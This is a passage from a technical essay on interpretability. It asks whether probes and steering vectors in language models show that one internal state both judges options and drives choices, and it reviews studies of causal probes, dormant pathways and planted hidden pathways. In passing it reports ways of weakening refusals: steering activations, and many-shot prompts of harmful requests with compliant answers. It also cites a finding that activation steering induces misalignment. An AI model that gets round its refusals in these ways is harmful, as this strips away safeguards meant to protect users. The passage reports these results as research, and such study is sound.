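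Shafran and Geva then fitted what they call causal probes. They averaged the output metric over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and required the probe to be a combination of them. Compared with ordinary probes, median steering scores rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The mean difference often steered about as well as the causal probes, so the method mainly fixes a weakness of ordinary probes.

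This makes the gap between reading and writing look less fundamental. Most of the information the probe needs is available in directions that strongly affect the output, but ordinary probe training doesn't favour those directions. A probe that steers badly may still be reading a state that influences behaviour, but through traces the state leaves in other directions of the activation.

The best direction for promoting a concept also changes with context, which is harder to reconcile with a single direction for each state. Shafran and Geva computed the locally best direction in different contexts. In most of the models, two such directions for the same concept had a cosine below 0.2, even in later layers. A defender of the dual-role reading could reasonably say that one state has different effects in different contexts, much as hunger leads to cooking in a kitchen and ordering in a restaurant,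 but would then have to give up the idea that one fixed vector captures all of the state's motivating role. The experiments also measured whether a model used words that express a concept, which differs from measuring what it is moved to do.

### Detecting an invented country

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares a case where one vector works for both reading and writing with a case where the two need different vectors. Both cases come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model.

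The first concerns output format. When they asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped it in code-block marks. They took the unembedding vector of the token that opens plain JSON and subtracted that of the token that opens a code block. The score along the resulting vector separates the two formats. Adding the vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping in every test, even though the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of 100 random vectors did this.

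The same vector clearly both reads and writes here, but this is close to trivial as evidence that one state plays two roles. The vector comes from the scores of the two tokens the model must choose between, and it was added near the last layer, so it reads a decision the model is about to output and writes to the same place.

The other case is questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onward, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of these questions. Galeone and colleagues built a detection vector from the unembedding vectors of cautious and confident opening words, and a refusal vector from those of refusing and complying words. The cosine between the two was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The mean difference between activations for invented and real entities had a cosine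 of −0.06 with the refusal vector.

Noise-cancelling probes can't fully explain this case, because the mean difference failed too. Adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. The detection vector built from opening words did better, cutting made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In terms of the four rival explanations, the mean difference captures something the model represents, which normally distinguishes invented entities, but adding it doesn't produce the expected refusals on these questions.

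They also turned the detection vector 15 degrees toward the refusal vector. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler fabrications, with one false alarm among 55 real questions. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed, because this test compared the rotated vector only with no steering. An earlier trial on 20 invented entities did compare angles. The plain detection vector reached 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

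### Why the cosine doesn't predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues found that a high cosine between the detecting and controlling vectors does not mean that the detecting vector will steer well.

The cosine between their reading and writing directions for format is 1 only because they used the same vector for both. When they instead built a format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector that controls format, as also happened with invented entities. The cosine also depends on the choice of detector. Two vectors that each separated invented from real entities almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the control vector.

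The two cases differed on a functional test of whether the vector that controls the behaviour can also detect it. The format vector passed, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal vector reached only about 0.7 for invented entities.

The cosine may be weaker evidence of the gap than Galeone and colleagues suggest. They still regard it as a robust signature, because it lies between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and hardly changes with instruction tuning, but a small, stable cosine could come largely from overlaps in their word lists. "I" counts as both cautious and refusing, "The" as both confident and complying, and "It" as cautious but complying. If all the words' vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11, although real word vectors aren't perpendicular.

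The models with similar cosines also behave very differently. When asked about an invented entity, Gemma usually makes up an answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refuses about 40% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B refuses every time. Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting and acting are separate faculties, which is too strong a conclusion for Llama. Llama refuses invented entities and answers questions about real ones, so some signal about which is which must reach its output. They accept this and leave open how the signal gets there. The result shows that Llama doesn't use their detection vector to refuse, but it may well use another representation of whether the entity is real.

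### When reading and writing fail separately

Some properties are readable but have no obvious writing direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass an activation through the same layers repeatedly, and uses a probe on that activation to predict whether the coming answer will be correct. Steering along directions chosen in seven ways, including the probe and the mean difference, did not consistently change the success rate on new questions. One adapter increased its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

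A score that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may track how easy the question is, and raising the score doesn't make the question easier. A preference seems different, since a model can choose a task without working anything out. So the failure to steer correctness is weak evidence about whether a model's evaluations motivate its choices.

Steering can also work where probing fails. A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming an object's color, when added to its activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors for this task worked on most of the models, with accuracies from 0.48 to 0.90, but no probe recovered the task's structure from the activations. A small neural network seemed to recover it, but did just as well in a control with arbitrary labels. If this result is right, a vector can make a model perform a task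 without corresponding to anything these probes can read, so successful steering is not enough to show that a probe would also work.

### There is no single steering vector

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that there is no single best writing direction, because you can add any vector that has no effect on the output without changing the steering.

In the two-number example, suppose again that later layers use only the first number. Steering with the vectors (1, 0), (1, −0.9) and (1, 5) then has exactly the same effect, but their cosines with the best probe are 0.74, 1 and −0.51. The steering vector will therefore appear related to the probe, identical to it or partly opposed to it, depending on which of the three an experimenter happens to find.

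The paper's conclusion is broader than its proof supports. The proof assumes that a small push has a linear effect and that u has no effect on any prompt. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that directions that are inert in one context may matter in another, so few or no directions may be exactly inert in every context.

The experiments support an approximate version. They steered two models toward five traits, such as politeness, and then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Trait classifiers gave the resulting text nearly the same scores, with average differences of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Similar scores are informative only if each vector changes the text substantially on its own. When vectors that point in partly opposite directions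 seem to have the same effect, there is reason to suspect that neither has much effect.

The added vectors weren't strictly inert. When they were as long as the steering vector, they shifted the model's token scores 54 to 105% as much as it did. They changed the output substantially, but in ways the classifiers didn't measure. The paper also estimates the number of inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, whatever the later layers do. Shafran and Geva's measurements of capacity are better evidence that many directions have little effect in any one context.

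Different probe directions can also work about equally well. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and vectors built from contrasting examples pointed in different directions, but they classified a model's medical errors into three types with nearly the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). Because there are many good detectors and many equivalent steering vectors, the cosine between one probe and one steering vector is a poor measure of whether a model uses what it represents.

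### Deriving a steering vector from a probe

A more optimistic result comes from robotics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a probe for a physical quantity supplies a vector that steers that quantity.

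Their probe is unusual because it predicts what the quantity will be after a given action, such as how high a mug will be after a particular movement. Suppose the model chooses among actions at random, and adding the derived vector at strength α multiplies each action's probability by exp(αψ), where ψ is the action's predicted outcome, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This shifts probability toward actions with higher predicted outcomes. As α increases, the average predicted outcome changes at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted outcomes. Variance can't be negative, so increasing α never lowers the average.

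If two equally likely actions lift a mug by 0 and 1 centimetres, the average lift is 0.5 centimetres. A push of strength 1 multiplies the odds of the 1-centimetre action by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 0.73 and the average lift to 0.73 centimetres.

They then tested a pretrained model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a task with two mugs. Steering along the probe's own direction achieved only 4 to 75% of the effect of their full method, depending on the quantity. The full method also uses the derivative of the model's action head, the final part that turns activations into movements, to find which change in the activation would raise the predicted outcome. The full method raised the target quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test states, and its direction agreed almost perfectly with one computed from a physical simulator.

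So a probe can lead to a good steering vector if one also knows how the model turns activations into actions. That fits the covariance example, where the best vector depended on what the later layers read. Defenders of the dual-role reading can also make a better prediction than a cosine near 1, namely that what the probe reads, passed through the model's later computation, should determine which steering vector will work.

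The robot's behaviour under steering is less encouraging for them. When Jeong and colleagues steered it toward the yellow-and-white mug, its arm passed a few centimetres closer to that mug but still headed for the white one, which was the goal of its task.

The theorem can't show that a model has a dual-role state, because it assumes that the vector that encodes the outcomes of actions also sets their probabilities. The experiments have to test whether a trained model is built that way.

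## Does an injected vector act as the natural state does?

Step 3 of the inference is that the state the score measures also drives the behaviour. A successful injection supports this only if the vector acts on the model as the natural state does. The injection might instead create an activation that the model never otherwise produces, and that activation might change the behaviour by a route that ordinary text never uses. Similarly, a doctor can make someone's leg kick by tapping below the knee, but footballers don't use that reflex to kick a ball.

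### Steered activations match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. A random shift has no chance of landing exactly on one of them.

A mean difference isn't random, because it's computed from the model's own activations. To cover this case, the paper treats the distance between a steered activation and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. A function of this kind is either zero for all weights or nonzero with probability one, so a single example of weights where the distance isn't zero proves that it is almost surely nonzero. Even a vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match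 that prompt's activation at the next token.

The theorem is a weaker objection than it seems. Adding a billionth of a steering vector would also produce an activation that no prompt produces, but nobody would expect the model to process it in a new way. It matters much more how far the steered activation lies from natural ones, and in which directions, and the theorem doesn't cover either.

Mishra and colleagues measured how far steered activations lie from natural ones in three small models. They searched for the tokens whose natural activations came closest to the steered ones. Even the closest were far away, and these tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model then answered as it does without steering. They also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model tended to stop refusing, as it does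 under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that prompting with examples and steering work differently inside the model. They may be right, but a long run of examples changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so total distance is weak evidence for this conclusion.

### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

The second half of the worry, about the route, is harder to test. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, constructed a case where an intervention has the intended effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. The construction uses interchange interventions along a single direction v of length one. The experimenter records the score along v on one input, the source, and then changes the activation on another input, the target, just enough to give it the source's score:

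h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v.

Suppose the activation of one component in a model consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for sentences about cats and −1 for sentences about dogs, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but raising it would cause later layers to make the model answer "cat". Cat sentences therefore produce (1, 0) and dog sentences (−1, 0). The model does distinguish cats from dogs, but the information it uses bypasses this component through the residual stream.

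An interchange of the first number has no effect, because nothing reads it. An interchange of the second has no effect either, because it is 0 on both inputs. Now let v point halfway between the two, so v = (0.71, 0.71). The cat sentence scores 0.71 and the dog sentence −0.71. Giving the dog sentence the cat sentence's score means adding 1.41 times v:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, which never happens on ordinary text, and the model answers "cat". The part of v that carries the information, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, has no effect on the answer. The change in the answer comes from the other part, which they call dormant and which carries no information. v would still look ideal to an experimenter, since its score separates the two kinds of sentence perfectly and changing the score changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues also prove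 that an equal mixture of the two parts changes the dormant number most. If v lies at an angle θ from the disconnected direction, that number changes by cos θ sin θ times the natural difference, which is largest at 45 degrees.

This is a clear example of Explanation 4, in which the score tracks something that does not naturally contribute to the behaviour. Both premises of the inference are true here, but its conclusion is false.

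They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John handing someone a drink, the model names Mary as the person who receives it. Earlier research had found that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this position. DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction along which interchange interventions best produce the intended change. They ran it both inside a feed-forward block that seems to play no part in the task and in the residual stream just after that block. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, that each intervention removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

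| Place | Along the DAS direction | Without the part that later weights ignore | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that should have had no effect removed most of the effect, as in the cat and dog example. Replacing the block's whole activation with the one from the other sentence made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects. DAS still found a direction after the block's weights were replaced with random ones, and that direction had a stronger effect than the original. The direction evidently depends more on the block's position in the network than on what the block has learned.

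Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend intervening in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it, so the real signal can't bypass an intervention there the way it bypasses one in the feed-forward block. Researchers added the preference and moral vectors to the residual stream, which makes a misleading result less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a direction there could also be constant on ordinary text and still affect later layers.

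### Illusion or discovery?

Makelov and colleagues called their result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and describe such results as discoveries about distributed representations, which are spread over many neurons. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it answers, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest.

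Their main objection is that the diagnostic test also rejects directions that everyone accepts as genuine. They show this with a toy network from the original paper whose output always equals its input. In their version, an input x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. On ordinary inputs the third number does all the work. But an interchange along (0.71, 0.71, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

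2 × 2 + 1 = 5,

just as if the third number had changed.

They then apply the test to the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the genuine direction would count as an illusion under this test.

This counterexample depends on the remaining vector having length less than one, because an interchange along a shorter vector makes a smaller change. If we first rescale the vector to length one, the output rises to 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original experiments did rescale, and they expect this to make the result worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. However, the dormant direction also passes after rescaling, so the test still can't distinguish the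 two directions in this network. With only one output, the part of any direction that affects the output is always a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real feed-forward block, where hundreds of independent directions affect the output.

Their more general point doesn't depend on the toy example. Natural variation usually has some component in directions that later weights ignore, because nothing in training prevents it. A direction that follows this variation will therefore also have an ignored part, which doesn't mean that anything is wrong.

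Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the feed-forward block reversed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can also look large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the task, so changing one should rarely reverse an answer. In their second experiment, DAS made the larger GPT-2 XL respond to one factual question with the answer to another. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work on any other. This is a fair criticism of the method, though a direction that works on one pair by a dormant route is still an example of the problem.

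Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got almost the same figures, reversing about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. Both groups also expect the geometry behind the construction to be common. They disagree about what a successful intervention is supposed to explain. Wu and colleagues count a route that the model can be made to use as a real part of its causal structure, even if ordinary inputs never activate it. That route is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

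The dual-role inference requires the second kind of explanation. A state moves the model to act, in the sense a besire requires, only if it does so when the model is choosing in the ordinary way. Showing that a model has a latent route from a vector to a choice doesn't establish step 3, even if "illusion" is the wrong word.

### Which vectors are exposed?

A mean difference can't steer through a strictly dormant direction. The activation's component along that direction is the same on every ordinary input, so its average is the same for both classes and the mean difference has no component there. In the cat and dog example, the mean difference is (2, 0), and adding it does nothing. A vector trained to change behaviour can steer through the dormant direction, because training can give it a component there.

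Fitted probes fall somewhere in between. In the previous section's example of correlated noise, the second number had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the best probe was proportional to (1, −9). A push of length one along that probe moves the second number by about ten standard deviations. The same push along the mean difference moves the first number by one standard deviation and doesn't change the second. A good probe relies on numbers that vary little, so adding its weights can push those numbers far outside their usual range. This is less of a problem for a heavily penalised probe, which is close to the mean difference.

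### When is leaving the natural region harmful?

Mean differences have a different problem, described by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They first ask how often interventions produce activations outside the region that a model's natural activations occupy. For interchange interventions on individual numbers, they prove that this must eventually happen for almost any shape of region.

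The simplest case is a disc of radius r centred on zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Similarly, a basketball player's height and a toddler's weight are each ordinary, but they don't occur together in one person.

The general theorem says that every such exchange stays inside the region exactly when the region contains every combination of the values its individual numbers can take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural activation that has one of the values and copying in the others, one at a time, from other natural activations. If every exchange stays inside the region, the finished combination must be inside it too. If the region also has no holes or dents, it has to be a box with its sides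 parallel to the axes. Correlated numbers don't fill a box, so some exchange will leave the region.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on Llama models: adding a mean difference, DAS, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because a shift can be harmless. If later weights map the direction of the shift to zero, the model computes the same thing as it would without the shift. A shift can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a number and the shift doesn't change that sign.

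They call a shift pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is silent on natural activations but affects the output once something wakes it. Their example is a small network that reads four numbers, (a, b, c, d). It has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 computes 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 computes b − 0.5
- unit 3 computes a + b − c − d

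The network assigns class A if the total output is above zero. Class A contains two activations, (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive for all four.

The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, but unit 3 now outputs 0.5, so the network chooses class A entirely through a unit that no natural activation uses. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates unit 1 and leaves unit 3 silent. One vector at one strength therefore has the intended effect on both inputs, but it works through the hidden route on the first and an ordinary route on the second. The example is somewhat contrived, since the average of the two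 class A activations wouldn't count as class A. But it shows that an ordinary mean difference can activate a unit that stays silent on all natural activations.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context signal to the network, it still classified the steered input as A while the signal was weak. When the signal was somewhat stronger, but still too weak to produce class C on its own, the network switched to class C. A vector that seems to have only the intended effect on the tested prompts may have a different effect on others.

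Whether a given shift is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. "Adding this vector makes the model choose the poem" is a claim about control (step 2 of the inference), and it is true whatever route the effect takes. A hidden pathway does undermine the claim that "the model chooses the poem because of the state this vector reads", which is about the natural mechanism (step 3). The same experiment can therefore establish the first claim and provide almost no evidence for the second. Grant and colleagues admit that they have no general way to tell which shifts are harmful.

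### Planting a wrong mechanism on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism, so a method for detecting them can't be checked against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two simple tasks. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

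Each planted unit measures the input to a later layer along some direction and fires only above a threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore inactive on those prompts and don't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes the later layer beyond its usual range can activate them. Switching them off afterwards shows whether the result depended on them. If the intervention produced the intended answer with the units on and a different one with them off, it was a wrong-mechanism success.

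In total, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in the residual stream, including whole-activation replacements, mean differences and DAS. The obvious check, measuring how far the altered activation lies from natural ones at the place of injection, failed to identify the wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models, and they never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking shift change the decision, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger one. This is surely due in part to their design, which puts the thresholds just beyond the natural range. Still, it shows that an activation can look normal where the vector is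 injected and have an abnormal effect later.

Their own test examines the later layers instead. For each feed-forward neuron after the injection, they record the range of its activations on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and divide the drop in the model's preference for the answer by the median preference on natural prompts. For example, if that median is 3 in log odds, and holding the neurons in range reduces the model's preference for "she" after an intervention from 4 to 1, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

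This clamping test worked well when individual neurons left their natural range, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. For some of the pathways, that result is nearly guaranteed, because clamping a planted unit that is normally silent is almost the same as switching it off. In the harder cases, the effect was spread over 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. There the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves the neurons toward natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronouns, which is no better than guessing. The test covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

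A vector trained to change behaviour may rely on a shortcut. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that the clamping test can detect, and 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The planted shortcut was easier for gradient descent to use than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. All of these interventions were in the residual stream, so the recommendation to work there did not prevent the problem.

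### How often does it happen in unmodified models?

To find out how often this problem occurs without planted pathways, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted units. They counted the successes that scored above 1, meaning that unusual neuron activity contributed more than a typical natural preference. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. With mean differences, the method closest to ordinary steering, at most 0.2% did, even though Liu and Chen added as much as five times the difference between the classes.

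The exception came from a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction that normally works or the main directions of natural variation. At the final token in Qwen, on the choice between "is" and "are", only about 6% of its attempts succeeded, and about 30% of those successes relied on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 in one version). Without planted units there is no way to confirm that these cases took a wrong route, and Liu and Chen call them candidates. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction in Pythia-6.9B, the same restricted search produced 2,232 successes, and none met the criterion.

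This result favors mean-difference steering, but the test can miss one kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94% of the cases where steering succeeded through the wrong mechanism and pushed single neurons outside their range. It detected at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A figure near zero therefore makes the first kind of pathway unlikely but doesn't rule out the second. The tasks are also much simpler than choosing between a poem and a list, and subject-verb agreement may have a cleaner mechanism than preference does.

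### Small and large doses

The three-unit network also shows how the route can change with the strength of the injected vector. The table lists the output from the two ordinary units and from the silent one as the mean difference is multiplied by different strengths.

| Strength | First class B input: ordinary units | First class B input: silent unit | Second class B input: ordinary units | Second class B input: silent unit |
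|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

At strength 0.5, the vector changes the network's choice on only one of the two inputs, the one it can change by an ordinary route. At strength 3, it changes the choice on both, but the silent unit contributes most of the output in each case. The weaker strength is therefore the better test here of a claim about the natural mechanism. Someone who recorded only the network's choices might prefer strength 3 because it succeeds on both inputs.

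In real models, the damage becomes visible at very large doses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered a model toward various traits and found that as the dose grew, trait expression rose and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 of Qwen3.5-27B's responses were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and four at strength 5.

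*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains part of this with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. As the dose increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier. In a useful range of doses, the target's tokens have gained probability but the model still spreads its predictions over many of them. Above that range, almost all the probability goes to the few tokens that the vector favours most, whatever the prompt. Behaviour at such doses mostly reflects the vector, so it is very weak evidence of how the model normally decides. Coherent output doesn't guarantee that the vector acted through the model's natural pathway either, since all the planted pathways led to ordinary words.

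Small interventions avoid activating hidden units that respond only to a strong push, but they can still work by an unnatural route. In the cat and dog example, later layers may respond in proportion to the dormant number, so a tenth of the intervention would have a tenth of the effect by the same unnatural route. A smooth, proportional response, like the one Yu and colleagues found for moral foundations, therefore doesn't show that the route is natural. It is better evidence of a natural route when the vector is a mean difference, as theirs was, because a mean difference has no strictly dormant part.

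It is also hard to tell whether a push is small. Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations by at most 6% of their average length. Suppose that average length is 100 and the score along the vector has a standard deviation of 2 across tasks. A push of 6 is then three standard deviations, enough to move an average task beyond nearly all natural ones. If the standard deviation were 10, the same push would be only 0.6 standard deviations, well within the natural range. Reporting the push in standard deviations of the score would be far more informative than reporting it as a percentage of length.

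Even when an injected vector has the right average strength, its distribution across tokens can be unnatural. When a prompt changes a model's behaviour, it shifts some tokens' activations more than others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to each. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods don't reproduce what prompts do inside the model. Estimating a separate strength for each token made steering more like prompting and more effective, although prompts still worked better for complex instructions.

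The most convincing steering result would therefore use a mean difference, keep the dose within the score's natural spread, and change behaviour about as much as it changes on ordinary prompts when the score changes by the same amount. La Cava and Tagarelli's moral vector is a mean difference, but its effect was too large. In Gemma 2 2B, it moved choices about five times as much as a good deed in the prompt did. An effect that is too large could come from a hidden route or from too high a dose, and lowering the dose until the scores match would help to separate the two. Replacing the score with its value on another real input sets the dose at a natural level, though the rest of the activation may still not fit that value.

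## Can two functions share one direction?

The best argument for a single state starts from the fact that, at one layer and token position, the activation h has only one score along a vector v, the number s = v·h. Suppose that the model's judgment of a task and its choice both depend on that activation only through s. Then any change to the activation that alters the input to one also alters the input to the other, because it must change s. This looks like one state playing both roles, if roles that can't be separated belong to one state.

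Two functions share one direction if both read only that direction, which neither probing nor steering tests. Suppose later layers compute the input to the judgment as a·h and the input to the choice as b·h, where h is the activation. Unless the weight vectors a and b lie along one line, some change to h alters one input and not the other. For example, adding the part of b that is perpendicular to a raises b·h and leaves a·h the same.

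One vector can still steer both computations. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the two computations share no input, but adding (1, 1) raises both inputs by 1. In general, if we scale a and b to the same length, their sum raises both inputs unless a and b point in opposite directions. So one vector steering two computations is very weak evidence that they share an input.

### Ways out of the argument

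The argument covers one layer and one token, but an experimenter can apply the same vector at any layer or token, and every token has its own score. Gilg and colleagues read their preference vector at the end of the user's turn and added it at the task tokens. The judgment could depend on the score at one of these places and the choice on the score at the other.

The two functions can also appear in different layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual mixture-of-experts model in which the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ most clearly at layer 9, where their averages are still only just under one standard deviation apart. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal comes later, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine with the harm direction does not exceed 0.10 at any layer.

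Even at a single place, another number in the activation can control how the model uses s. Suppose the choice depends on g × s, where g is normally 1 but becomes −1 when the prompt tells the model to pick the worse task. Changing g from 1 to −1 reverses the choice without changing the judgment. On ordinary prompts g never varies, so s alone appears to determine the choice. This g works like the dial on the thermostat, and a Humean would say it plays the role of the desire.

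A weaker exception arises when two later computations use the same number but respond to different parts of its range. The judgment might improve as s rises from 0 to 2 and then level off, while the choice responds only above 2. Pushing s from 0 to 2 would then change only the judgment, and pushing it from 2 to 4 would change only the choice. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that single neurons in Llama and GPT-2 that respond to several concepts often have a typical range of values for each, with limited overlap. This only makes the exception more plausible, because it concerns what a neuron's value indicates, not how later layers use it. Even if the exception occurs, there is still only one state, just as a fire alarm that sounds at 60 degrees and a sprinkler that opens at 70 both respond to one temperature.

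### Two quantities in one vector

The last alternative explanation is the most troublesome in practice, because a vector can be the sum of two components that usually rise and fall together.

Suppose an activation holds two numbers, s₁ and s₂. Later layers use s₁ only to judge a task and s₂ only to choose one. Across ordinary prompts, both have a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.95, because whatever raises one usually raises the other. Now take the vector

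v = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71).

The score along v has the same correlation with s₁ as with s₂:

√((1 + 0.95)/2) ≈ 0.99.

So a probe along v predicts both the judgment and the choice almost perfectly. Adding v at strength 1.41 raises s₁ and s₂ by 1 each, so the model judges the task more favourably and is more likely to choose it. v satisfies both experimental premises of the inference, but s₁ and s₂ are separate quantities, each with one role. This is the second of the four rival explanations, two states that occur together.

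Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem if we use mean differences. The mean difference is proportional to (1, 0.95) if we sort the prompts by whether the model judges the task good (s₁ above 0), and to (0.95, 1) if we sort them by whether it chooses the task (s₂ above 0). These vectors are about 3 degrees apart, and most researchers would call them the same direction.

Probes can separate s₁ and s₂ better. With enough data, a probe fitted to predict s₁ approaches (1, 0) and one fitted to predict s₂ approaches the perpendicular direction, (0, 1). But a penalty on large weights pulls both toward v, and with λ = 1 they are only about 8 degrees apart.

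The prompts useful for separating the two roles are those where s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, so the model judges a task good but declines it, or judges it bad but chooses it. With a correlation of 0.95, this happens on about 10% of prompts. An experimenter could also separate the roles by adding (1, 0), which changes only the judgment. However, s₁ − s₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.32 on ordinary prompts, so this push moves the difference by about three standard deviations, which is much further off-distribution than the intervention that moves s₁ and s₂ together.

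### The refusal direction

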